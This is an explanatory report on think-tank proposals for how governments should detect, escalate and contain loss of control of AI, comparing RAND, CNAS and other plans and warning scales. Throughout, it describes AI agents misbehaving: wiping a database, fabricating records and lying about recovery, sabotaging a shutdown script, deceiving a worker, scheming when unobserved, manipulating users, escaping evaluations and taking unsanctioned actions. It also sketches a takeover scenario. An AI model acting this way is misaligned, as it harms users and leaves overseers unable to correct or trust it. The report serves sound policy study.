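# Think-tank proposals for government preparedness against loss of control of AI

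## What does losing control of AI mean, and how do governments prepare for emergencies?

Loss of control of AI is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The mathematician I. J. Good raised the problem in 1965, when he predicted an "ultraintelligent machine" that would be the last invention humanity need ever make, so long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the countries present signed a declaration that named "unintended issues of control" among the risks of advanced AI. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that his officers had to think about autonomous systems that might one day evade human oversight, but added that he was not forecasting a Hollywood film. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house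 of the British Parliament, set out both statements for a debate in January 2026.

The systems at issue are general-purpose AI models, which can write text and code, analyse images and operate a computer. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers feed a model enormous quantities of data while an automatic procedure adjusts the strength of the connections inside it (its "weights") until the output is good. Developers do not write the resulting behaviour by hand and cannot fully predict it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. "Frontier AI" means the most capable of these models at a given time, and "frontier developers" are the companies that build them. These companies increasingly sell the models as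 agents, which run programs, send messages and spend money without a person approving each step, so a bad output can lead directly to a harmful action.

### Definitions

Definitions of loss of control are roughly the same, except on how severe the situation must be. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) was written for RAND, an American nonprofit research institution, at the request of the British government. It defines loss of control as situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, focuses on the human operator. It defines loss of control as a hypothetical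 state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" the unwanted outcome.

Definitions of loss of control range from broad to strict, with two official ones at the extremes. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the danger that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Under the much stricter definition from Bengio and colleagues, systems must operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

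These definitions disagree about a real incident. In 2025 a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. Read literally, the EU wording counts this as loss of control, because the user could not reliably direct the system. It was not loss of control by the standard of Bengio and colleagues, since anyone could have switched the agent off. Under RAND's definition, the answer depends on whether the damage could have been catastrophic, which has more to do with whose database it was than with what the agent did. Under the Institute for Security and Technology's, it depends on whether the operator could recover the data. A government that required companies to report every loss of control would receive a great many reports or almost none, depending on which definition the law used. Somani and colleagues therefore want governments and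 developers to agree on a shared definition.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make the more basic criticism that hardly anyone defines control before discussing its loss. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and say that it comes in levels and always belongs to someone in particular. This is useful for emergency planning because a company may have lost control of its model while a government can still cut the power to the building. On their account, people can also lose control through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it. They accept that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time, and so broad a definition is little help to an official who has to decide whether to declare an emergency.

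### Apollo's three degrees

In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, looked at how other writers had described loss of control instead of adding another definition. They reviewed 130 papers and reports, found 40 scenarios, and kept the 12 that gave enough detail to estimate the damage in dollars. They then placed the 12 on scales of severity (how many people suffer and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), and from this distinguished three degrees of loss of control.

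A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can stop it easily. One example is the wiped database. Another is when OpenAI's Operator agent bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control, though they accept that some may be early signs of something worse.

Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and at high cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall into this category. In one of them, by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. Engineers eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

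Strict loss of control is permanent and total. The remaining four scenarios all end in human extinction.

The lower boundary is less firm than it looks. Stix and colleagues put it at about $1.4 billion of damage, based on a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security of what counts as a national-level event. That figure is the department's threshold for cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Damage of $500 million to a power grid would therefore count as a national-level event if a hacker caused it, but only as a deviation on Apollo's scale if an AI system did. Stix and colleagues also had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both scales. As a result, their graph cannot distinguish an enormous disaster that ends in a day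 from a modest one that nobody can stop. They acknowledge that the boundaries are not exact.

These terms are still useful. In its own summary, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research argues that each degree needs different legal duties and a different response, and that people who confuse them will overreact to small failures and prepare too little for large ones. Emergency planning mostly concerns the middle degree, because a company can handle a deviation by itself and nobody is left to respond after a strict loss of control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. Only the extremely costly cases call for a response plan. For the impossible ones, he wants governments to spend beforehand on measures such as power plant shutdown switches that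 only a person can operate by hand, so that regaining control would be costly but possible.

### Misuse, accident and attack

If a criminal tells a model to break into a bank and it does, that is misuse rather than loss of control, because the model did what its user wanted. Bengio and colleagues classify misuse as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, in which the system acts against the intentions of its developers or users and there may be no human culprit.

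The difference matters because governments wrote most of their emergency powers for misuse, accidents or attacks. The 2011 Homeland Security assessment sorted hazards into natural, technological and adversarial ones, with the last caused by human enemies. An AI system that copied itself onto outside servers would fit none of these categories well. No one would have intended it, as with an accident, but the system would behave like an attacker and might adapt to what the defenders did. Police could not arrest it, and threatening to fine its developer would not bring it back under control.

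People might also cause loss of control deliberately, by building or instructing a system to escape, whether out of malice or because they believe humans should have less power over AI. Bengio and colleagues add that people who grow attached to AI systems may want to free them from restrictions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts the deliberate release of highly autonomous agents as loss of control. Catching the person responsible does not stop the system, so a legal power that first required proof of who meant harm would come too late.

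Loss of control can also be gradual. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising real oversight because the AI's decisions are too fast or too opaque, because they trust it too much, or because their competitors have already handed the job to AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this losing control *to* AI, as distinct from losing control *of* AI. The emergency proposals deal almost entirely with losing control *of* AI, which is reasonable because a gradual loss has no clear moment at which to raise the alarm. But a country could carry out every one of these proposals and still lose control gradually.

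### The emergency cycle

Emergency services, hospitals and security teams all respond to emergencies in much the same steps. In a ransomware attack on a hospital, for example, criminals scramble its files and demand payment. A technician notices that files on one server are unreadable (detection). She lacks the authority to take patient records offline, so she phones the duty director, who has it (escalation). The director disconnects the affected part of the network, and the wards switch to paper (containment). Over the following days, engineers remove the malicious software, restore the files from backups and work out how the attackers got in (recovery).

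Every step depended on something arranged in advance: the backups, the paper forms, the director's phone number, and the rule that let the director order a shutdown. Making such arrangements is called emergency preparedness. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early paper on the subject, applied the idea to AI by drawing on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, fields in which experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing.

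Gruetzemacher maps AI incidents onto the standard American guidance for cyber incidents, which adds two steps. The first is verification, between detection and containment, because strange activity in a log may be a bug, a test or an ordinary hacker. The second is eradication, before recovery, because a system that works against its operators could leave dormant copies on other machines. If the restrictions were lifted too early, those copies could restart the emergency.

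AI makes each stage of the cycle harder. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies mainly on developers' own testing and monitoring, and that models may behave differently in tests than in use. They found no clear threshold for escalating an incident to an emergency response. They also doubted that firewalls and malware scanners would be enough for containment, and drastic alternatives such as shutting down networks or power would themselves hurt people. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems. Verma (2026) writes in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the companies moved quickly to contain the agents, but that their ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what the agents can do.

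### Who writes the proposals, and who receives them

A think tank researches public policy and tries to persuade governments to adopt its conclusions, but it has no power to carry them out. RAND and the Institute for Security and Technology are think tanks, and Apollo Research does similar work alongside its testing of models. All three have a stake in the debate. The Institute for Security and Technology drew on a working group that included frontier AI companies. Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators need deeper access to models, which may well be right, but it makes its own living as an evaluator.

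Three government bodies come up often in the think-tank proposals. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests them and researches ways to keep AI systems under control. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency, would deal with the consequences if an AI system got into the computer networks of a water company or hospital.

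### Testing a proposal

Whether an official could act on a proposal depends on how it answers five questions.

1. Who acts? The answer should be a named office. "Stakeholders" do not have a duty officer.
2. On what trigger? It should be an event that somebody can observe, or a threshold that somebody can measure.
3. With what legal power?
4. By what deadline?
5. With what money and staff?

A proposal that governments strengthen their readiness for AI incidents doesn't specify who should act, what should trigger action, how quickly, under what legal authority or with what resources. A more specific proposal might require CISA's duty officer to convene the affected cloud companies within two hours of a developer's report that a model has copied itself elsewhere, under a named statute and with a standing team of ten. An official who thought this was a terrible idea could still estimate its cost,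 draft it or reject it. Vague proposals sometimes reflect real uncertainty, though. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, and a precise trigger based on a guess might be worse than none.

A proposal can be specific and still be impossible to carry out. An order to delete every copy of a freely downloadable model within an hour could specify who must act and what triggers it, but nobody could comply. Feasibility depends on four conditions, and the first is legal authority. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) wanted the federal government to improve its awareness of AI risks, its ability to adapt policy quickly and its readiness for incidents. It found that the administration's AI Action Plan left open questions about the government's authority to do so. At the start of 2026, Britain had no law specific to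 AI.

The second condition is technical means. A minister may have full legal authority to order a shutdown but no way to find every copy of the AI system. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Staff and money come third. The quality of the evidence matters here because officials assigned to an AI night desk are unavailable for other work. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of behaviours that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-copying, and judged the risk "weakly plausible". They use this phrase to grade the quality of the evidence, not to estimate the probability of loss of control. They advise regulators with tight budgets not to divert resources from dangers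 with stronger evidence, but they too favour sustained spending on better tests. The models they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier, a year before the breakouts of summer 2026.

The last condition is that the companies cooperate, because they hold the models and logs and employ most of the people who understand them. It is much easier for a law to make a company hand over a document than to make an engineer report early, on thin evidence, that something looks wrong.

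## What do the main reports recommend, and are they specific enough to act on?

Three general reports set out how a government should prepare for an AI emergency. A group of independent and university researchers wrote one in 2024, RAND published another in July 2025, and CNAS published the third in November 2025. All three recommend rehearsals and safer ways for AI company employees to report alarming things they see at work. The reports differ mainly in how much of their advice an official could act on.

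Early in 2024, before any of these reports, a small company called Gladstone AI wrote an action plan under a contract with the US State Department. Its best-known proposal was a new federal agency that would license the training of the most powerful models. Licensing is a way to prevent emergencies, and Congress would have had to pass a law before the agency could do anything. The later reports mostly focused on what existing agencies could do.

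### Three invented emergencies

Akash Wasil of Georgetown University wrote *AI Emergency Preparedness* with Everett Smith, Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock, and addressed it to the US federal government. They used scenario analysis, writing a plausible story about each threat and asking how the government would notice it, what it could do, and where it would fail. They did not estimate how likely the scenarios were, but they listed five assumptions behind them, including that progress could accelerate sharply once AI systems can do AI research, and that developers may be unable to control the goals of the agents they build. They concede that some of the threats would be considerably less likely if all five assumptions were false. RAND takes a similar approach in its Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence) exercises, but participants play the senior committee of the National Security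 Council and have to recommend a response.

The loss-of-control scenario takes place inside one company. Its previous model, working as an assistant, made AI research two to three times faster, and preliminary estimates for the new one suggest ten times. Tests show that the new model is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably. It can also tell when it is being tested, which makes all the other test results hard to trust. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the executives refuse because they expect a less careful competitor to build the same thing. Over the next few days or months, the staff understand fewer and fewer of the experiments. By then, earlier versions of the model have designed most of the security measures meant to contain it. The model has won the executives' trust with real scientific results, so they give it more computing power, and eventually it attempts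 a takeover.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that the time to intervene is before the runaway research begins. They call their particular takeover scenario, which involves engineered pandemics, quite unlikely, but their conclusion depends little on it.

In the theft scenario, a developer stops work on a similar model until it has better safeguards, and a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help. In the biological weapons scenario, an incautious company publishes the weights of a model that can help design pathogens, and within months someone finds a cheap way around its safeguards. Nobody can take weights back once they are out, so Wasil and colleagues propose only preventive measures for these two scenarios. They describe a response only for loss of control.

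The exercise produced ten recommendations, and the most concrete are about detection. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the US AI Safety Institute (since restructured as CAISI) or CISA interview researchers at the top three to five frontier AI companies every month. At least one government hotline would have staff who can recognise an AI emergency, perhaps at the tip lines that CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI already run. Auditors would work inside the companies. A new preparedness office, modelled on the White House pandemic office, would forecast dangerous capabilities, write response plans and alert the president.

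These proposals address specific failures. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report the results of their safety tests, but it did not require them to report anything alarming that an engineer noticed outside a formal test. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to call, and a senior official might do nothing because faster research doesn't sound like a national security threat.

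The response plan is much less detailed. Wasil and colleagues recommend that, within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs, the federal government halt further development of the system, secure its weights and bring together AI and national security experts. They name no statute under which anyone could order the halt. They leave to future work what powers the government would need, such as the ability to shut down a data centre quickly, but add that it may need to hold them before the emergency begins. They also don't specify which warning signs start the 48 hours, although the jump to tenfold acceleration in their scenario is a candidate.

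They also argue that a government can invest in preparedness "without affecting innovation". That is true of a hotline, but it is hard to reconcile with a compulsory halt, or with their expectation that the United States would probably nationalise AI development in such a crisis.

### RAND's twelve recommendations

Somani and colleagues focused only on loss of control and wrote for governments in general. They found gaps in detection, escalation and containment.

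Three gaps beyond those already described matter for what a government might do. Independent evaluators check only a limited part of the testing that developers do on their own models. Anyone can download and modify an open model, with little oversight of what happens next. Companies' published safety frameworks also differ on how to escalate a risk, so the same warning sign could reach the chief executive at one company and stay with an engineering team at another.

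The recommended steps on detection are groundwork. Governments and developers should agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers and researchers should build standard benchmarks and make them more reliable. Governments should improve the flow of information between everyone involved and track computing resources, since an escaped system would need hardware to run on.

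On escalation, developers should write clear protocols for passing warnings upward and train their staff to use them. Governments should set up disclosure channels and protect whistleblowers. Companies, AI safety institutes and government departments should coordinate better across sectors and borders. Mandatory reporting of AI risks and incidents is the only one of the twelve recommendations that would clearly place a new legal duty on companies, and governments need only "consider" it.

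Developers are mostly responsible for containment. They should prepare fast, flexible measures, do more research on containment, and build validated safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The government should encourage a good safety culture and help protect model weights and algorithmic techniques from theft.

That division of labour is odd in a report about emergency response. Somani and colleagues doubt that existing safeguards would contain a loss-of-control event, yet none of their headline recommendations gives the state a way to contain one if the company fails. They also set no threshold for when a minister should declare an emergency. The closest they come is the detection criteria and the developers' own escalation protocols.

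The report lays out the problem well and would be useful to anyone in a government department who is new to the subject. But it contains little that an official could use to draft policies or plans.

### Named offices and a budget

Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) wrote *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* for a Trump administration that was wary of regulation. The report's extensive administrative detail reflects Janet Egan's experience working on technology policy in the Australian prime minister's department. Loss of control is only one of several dangers it covers, along with automated cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its central argument is that AI risk is "a public problem in private hands" because the government is responsible for national security, but the people who understand the technology work for the companies.

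One proposal is for CAISI to lead on AI risk across the federal government, with a budget of $59.2 million a year. That would be three to six times the $10 million to $20 million it got in the 2025 budget. It would still be less than the $88 million the proposal cites for CAISI's British counterpart in 2026, and would equal about 0.05 percent of US private investment in AI in 2024. Pay is part of the problem, since the highest salary in the government's 2025 AI evaluation budget was $164,000 a year, while OpenAI was advertising evaluation jobs at $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares.

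Companies might also stop sharing information with the government. OpenAI and Anthropic had been voluntarily giving CAISI early access to their models, but Egan and colleagues give two reasons this could stop. Lawyers reportedly advised one frontier developer not to help the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because doing so might expose it to liability or regulation. And Anthropic drew criticism when it disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, under some prompts, would try to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists. Models from other companies, which had not published such findings, turned out to do the same.

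They recommend that Congress first protect AI whistleblowers. A bill to do that, from Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte, had been in committee since May 2025. Meanwhile, they want the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to work with CAISI on a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing, to use if the voluntary arrangements break down.

Egan and colleagues look to the Defense Production Act for the legal power. This Korean War statute lets the president direct industry for national defence. Under Section 705, the president can order assessments of an industry and subpoena information from companies. The government carried out 17 such assessments between 2018 and 2024. President Biden's executive order used the same section for the reporting rules that Wasil and colleagues relied on. Critics objected that he had stretched a defence power into peacetime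 regulation, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The act's authorisation lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it by the start of November. Egan and colleagues are aware of these difficulties and want officials to work out in advance whether another law would serve better.

Compulsory sharing would begin once evidence emerged that voluntary sharing was failing. This trigger is the proposal's weak point, because a company that quietly stops sharing leaves very little evidence, and the government would find out late. Whistleblowers might reveal some of these cases, which is perhaps why their protection comes first.

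Egan and colleagues also recommend a standing working group on AI and national security, under the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. They model it on the Cyber Response Group, which has brought senior officials together since 2016, whether or not there is a crisis, and can set up a separate operational team for a serious incident, as it did for the SolarWinds hack of 2020. The AI group would write policy playbooks listing which legal powers fit each scenario and whom officials must notify. Without them, officials would have to start from scratch each time, and a typical federal rule takes two to three years. They note that the national plan for cyber incidents, first published in 2016, went eight years without substantial revision.

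To prepare for incidents, CNAS recommends that AI companies help update CISA's response playbooks and take part in the planned AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC), where companies and government would exchange warnings. It also recommends regular tabletop exercises, a formal review after each incident, and talks on incident response with other countries, including adversaries.

### The five questions

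Here is how the recommendations in the three reports answer the five questions from the previous section.

| | *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) | Somani and colleagues (2025) | Egan and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | AI Safety Institute or CISA for interviews; a new office for planning; "the federal government" for the halt | "Governments", developers, AI safety institutes | CAISI, CISA, Congress, the National Security Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy |
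| On what trigger? | Warning signs of runaway AI research, with exact red lines left to future plans | None; they note that no threshold exists | Evidence that voluntary sharing is failing, with no measure given |
| With what legal power? | None named for the halt | None named; mandatory reporting is something to "consider" | Defense Production Act, section 705, for information; playbooks to list other powers |
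| By what deadline? | 48 hours for the first response; none for building the system | None | None |
| With what money and staff? | No budget; a description of the skills needed | None | $59.2 million a year for CAISI |

Suppose a developer phones the government on a Friday night to report that one of its models seems to have copied itself to an outside server. Under the recommendations of Wasil and colleagues, a trained person would answer and have a flowchart with the right phone numbers. Under those of Egan and colleagues, the person on duty could call a well-staffed CAISI and a working group whose members already knew each other, and could look up which powers might apply. Under those of Somani and colleagues, the developer would probably have caught the problem sooner and would have its own containment plan. The person on duty would not know whether this was an emergency under any of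 the three sets of recommendations.

There is some evidence that agreed escalation thresholds matter. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants had no agreed point at which an AI incident became a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Setting such thresholds was among the priorities they came away with. Officials in a real crisis would probably argue for longer, since they would be more tired and more afraid of being blamed.

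### The case for general advice

It may be unfair to expect more detail, because nobody has seen a full loss-of-control emergency, and a detailed plan could do harm if officials followed it during a different kind of emergency. Trained people, working phone lines and some practice at cooperating with AI companies are useful whatever form the emergency takes. Wasil and colleagues see it as a strength of preparedness that policymakers don't have to predict how likely each threat is. Egan and colleagues point out that early rules inevitably rest on projections. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4, and argue that the United States would have lost transformative breakthroughs if policymakers had followed it.

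In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem as agents spread through the economy. If he is right, a country needs the general ability to absorb and recover from many different incidents more than it needs a plan for any one of them.

This is a good reason to keep the triggers vague, but not to be vague about everything else. Which office takes the calls, who may give orders and who pays for overnight staffing hardly depend on what the AI system is doing. Egan and colleagues were as uncertain about the threat as anyone, but they still named the agencies and gave a budget figure.

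Vague triggers are also becoming harder to defend as people try to write precise ones. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven indicators of loss of control, beginning with scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* describes a framework in which a few events should trigger escalation immediately, before harm is confirmed, because the time to intervene is short. These events include help with making biological or nuclear weapons, the removal of a model's weights, and loss of developer control. A security team can observe the removal of weights, but someone still has to judge whether developers have lost control.

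Even a good trigger needs a response plan. The Future Society's *AI security policy* notes that California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents, but that the United States has no federal plan for what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

### What 24 experts thought would work

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) partly addresses whether governments would adopt such measures. It reports a study in which 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three online rounds in January and February 2025. They considered how far each could push developers to make a catastrophe less likely, and how desirable and feasible it was. The study used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over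 several rounds, usually after seeing a summary of the group's earlier answers, to move towards agreement or identify where it disagrees.

The panel judged most of the 11 categories to be of uncertain desirability and feasibility, and by the last round it had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them. Only two stood out as promising: incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were the strict ones, including mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The panel also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on measures that do not need federal action, such as well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who test models for flaws.

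The panel's ratings support only some of the three reports' proposals. The panel rated disclosure highly, which supports whistleblower channels and perhaps the interviews that Wasil and colleagues propose. Resident auditors, compulsory testing and an order to halt a model look much more like the categories it rated lowest. The match is loose, though, because the study covered incentives that make a catastrophe less likely, not ways to handle one already under way. A hotline or a drill fits none of the highest- or lowest-rated categories.

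The panel also had only 24 experts, so one who changed their mind would move any percentage by about four points, and another 24 might have ranked the categories differently. All the panellists were based in the United States, so their answers are weak evidence about Britain, where a government with a parliamentary majority can pass a law far more easily than a president can. They answered in the weeks when a new administration was cancelling its predecessor's AI order, which would make anyone doubt the prospects of federal regulation, and more than a year before AI agents broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026. It's also unclear from the three rounds alone whether the panel grew more sceptical because its members learned from each other's arguments or because they drifted towards the prevailing mood.

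A larger survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), had quite different results. Researchers asked 76 experts, in fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes and weapons of mass destruction, about 27 measures. The experts judged a broad range of them effective and technically feasible. Independent audits before release stood out, along with risk assessments before release and the sharing of incident reports and security information.

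Respondents to both surveys favour getting information out of the companies. Much of their apparent disagreement over audits comes from different meanings of "feasible". The larger survey asked whether a measure was technically feasible, while the Delphi panel was judging laws and policies and had little faith that the federal government would pass them. An outside audit can be practical and still have no chance in Congress. This is moderately good news for emergency planning, since political obstacles can disappear quickly after a frightening incident, and a government that had already worked out the technical side could then move fast.

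Until that happens, businesses and civil society may have to do more. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* lists steps they could take under existing law and market conditions, from managing technical risks to rewarding safer companies, and draws on interviews and five tabletop exercises. These steps might well prevent some emergencies. But customers and insurers can only put pressure on a company, and a company that has lost control of its model may be unable to comply even if it wants to.

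## How would a government get early warning?

Intelligence agencies already have a method for spotting threats before they arrive, known as indications and warning. American analysts developed it in the early Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. They start with the event they fear and work backwards to the steps an enemy would have to take first. An invading army has to bring fuel, ammunition and field hospitals up to the border, so analysts list those movements as indicators and direct satellites and informants to look for them. An indication is evidence that one of the listed steps is happening. A single indication rarely proves much, since armies also move fuel for exercises, but when several appear together, analysts warn someone who can act and who ideally already has a scripted response.

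Warning can fail even when a government collects good intelligence. In autumn 1973, Israeli military intelligence watched Egypt and Syria mass troops near their borders with Israel, but its senior analysts explained the signs away and thought war unlikely until almost the last moment.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapted the method to AI after four closed-door discussions between April and October 2025, interviews with researchers, and two tabletop exercises. In their version, an indicator is a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an indication is a documented case of that behaviour, in a laboratory or in real use.

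The adaptation is weaker than the original method, because an army cannot invade without fuel, but nobody knows which steps an AI system must go through before people lose control of it. The list therefore contains worrying behaviours rather than necessary preparations. A system might show several of these behaviours for years without causing a disaster, or cause one in a way that nobody listed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility by naming "unknown unknowns" as a limit of their scheme.

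### Seven indicators

| Indicator | Meaning | A case that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to follow the intended ones | Models in tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research acted covertly less often when they recognised the test |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight, or working with other AI systems to get around human control | Models trained on user feedback learned to target the 2 percent of users who were susceptible and behaved normally with the rest |
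| Deception | Creating false beliefs by lying or leaving things out | In a test, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment, so that he would solve a "prove you are human" puzzle for it |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Getting access, permissions, data or human help beyond what anyone allowed | None of its own |
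| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a wrong goal picked up in training | A game-playing agent that always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level kept running right when researchers moved the coin |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour through updates and use | ChatGPT's behaviour changed over time |

The evidence for the seven is uneven. For drift, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues rely largely on a 2023 paper by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. The developer had updated the models in between, which is different from a model losing its safety training through use. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also count insecure code from AI assistants as goal misgeneralisation, citing an analysis that found vulnerabilities in about 12 percent of more than 7,700 files. A simpler explanation, which they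 also mention, is that the assistants learned from public code with the same flaws.

Some indicators are also much easier to watch for than others. Ordinary security software can log unauthorised resource acquisition, which shows up as odd permission requests, unexpected network connections or data leaving the organisation. Scheming is harder to detect because an analyst has to find gaps and contradictions in a model's written reasoning, which does not always match how the model reached its answer. In February 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classed none of their 11 cases as unauthorised resource acquisition, although in one of them models had copied their own weights to another server. Six months later, the summer's incidents had all involved it.

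### The warning levels

The scheme has a baseline and five warning levels. "Production" here means real use, as opposed to a test.

| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | AI systems operate normally, with no indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indications appear only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Several research findings converge on the same indicator, or isolated incidents occur in production; and/or the behaviour appears in deployment but stays sporadic |
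| 3, high | Multiple production incidents show consistent patterns across deployments; two or more indicators appear in the same system or context; and/or earlier anomalies become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
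| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms, including containment, have fundamentally failed, corrective measures do not work and harm is happening at scale; and/or a system has operated autonomously in pursuit of misaligned goals, with effects cascading through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

The scale also has a separate line, above which nobody can return the system to a safe state without destructive measures. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the three authors, Verma put this line between Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3 the situation is serious but people can still correct it, while at Level 4 they may start to lose that ability.

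Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the current level, but they wrote that all seven indicators had appeared in experiments, research and production, so Levels 0 and 1 were already out of date when the scale was published.

The upper levels are hard to tell apart because each lists several conditions, and it is unclear whether a situation must meet all of them or any one. In 2025, for example, a coding agent wiped a company's database, invented more than 4,000 user records that hid the deletion, and wrongly told its user that recovery was impossible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found three indicators in the case: deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case also involved concealment and measurable harm. If any one condition is enough, it reached Level 4, months before the scale was published. If Level 4 requires all of them, it did not, because harm to one company is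 not "widespread". If the test is whether people could undo the damage, the case belongs at Level 3 or below.

### Grading the summer of 2026

On 6 August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology applied its scale to three sets of real incidents in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Claude models had reached the live systems of three organisations during evaluations. In tests by UK AISI, agents had taken 17 unsanctioned actions, and one agent had used fake identities to push malicious code into an open-source project. The institute judged that together these reached Level 2, because the behaviour had moved from testing into real systems and the incidents pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

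That reading is defensible, but so are several others. All of the incidents began inside evaluations, which suggests Level 1, although the evaluations were hardly controlled. The institute found two indicators in the Hugging Face intrusion, resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation, and two in the same system is a condition for Level 3. It found three in the UK AISI case, resource acquisition, deception and manipulation, and three in a single case is a condition for Level 4. The institute called that case the most concerning, yet did not explain why it stayed at Level 2. The most likely reason is that nobody had lost control in any lasting way, since a human maintainer rejected the malicious code and Hugging Face contained its intruder. But reversibility separates Level 3 from Level 4, so it does not explain a Level 2 rating.

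By late September the word "sporadic" also looked doubtful. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour, and that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. Many of those episodes may be trivial, but it would be hard to describe tens of thousands of them as "infrequent edge cases", the phrase used in the Level 2 condition.

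One problem is that the scale does not specify what it grades. Britain's terrorism threat level, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite as a model, describes the whole country at a given time. But their conditions sometimes describe the state of the world ("widespread production incidents") and sometimes a single case or system. A government could reasonably want to grade both, but it would need a separate scale for each.

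### Who would declare a level, and what would follow?

In the Institute for Security and Technology interview, Verma said the levels help policymakers find the point at which to pause, take stock and intervene. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the levels without saying who would declare one or what action should follow. They promised mitigation strategies in later publications.

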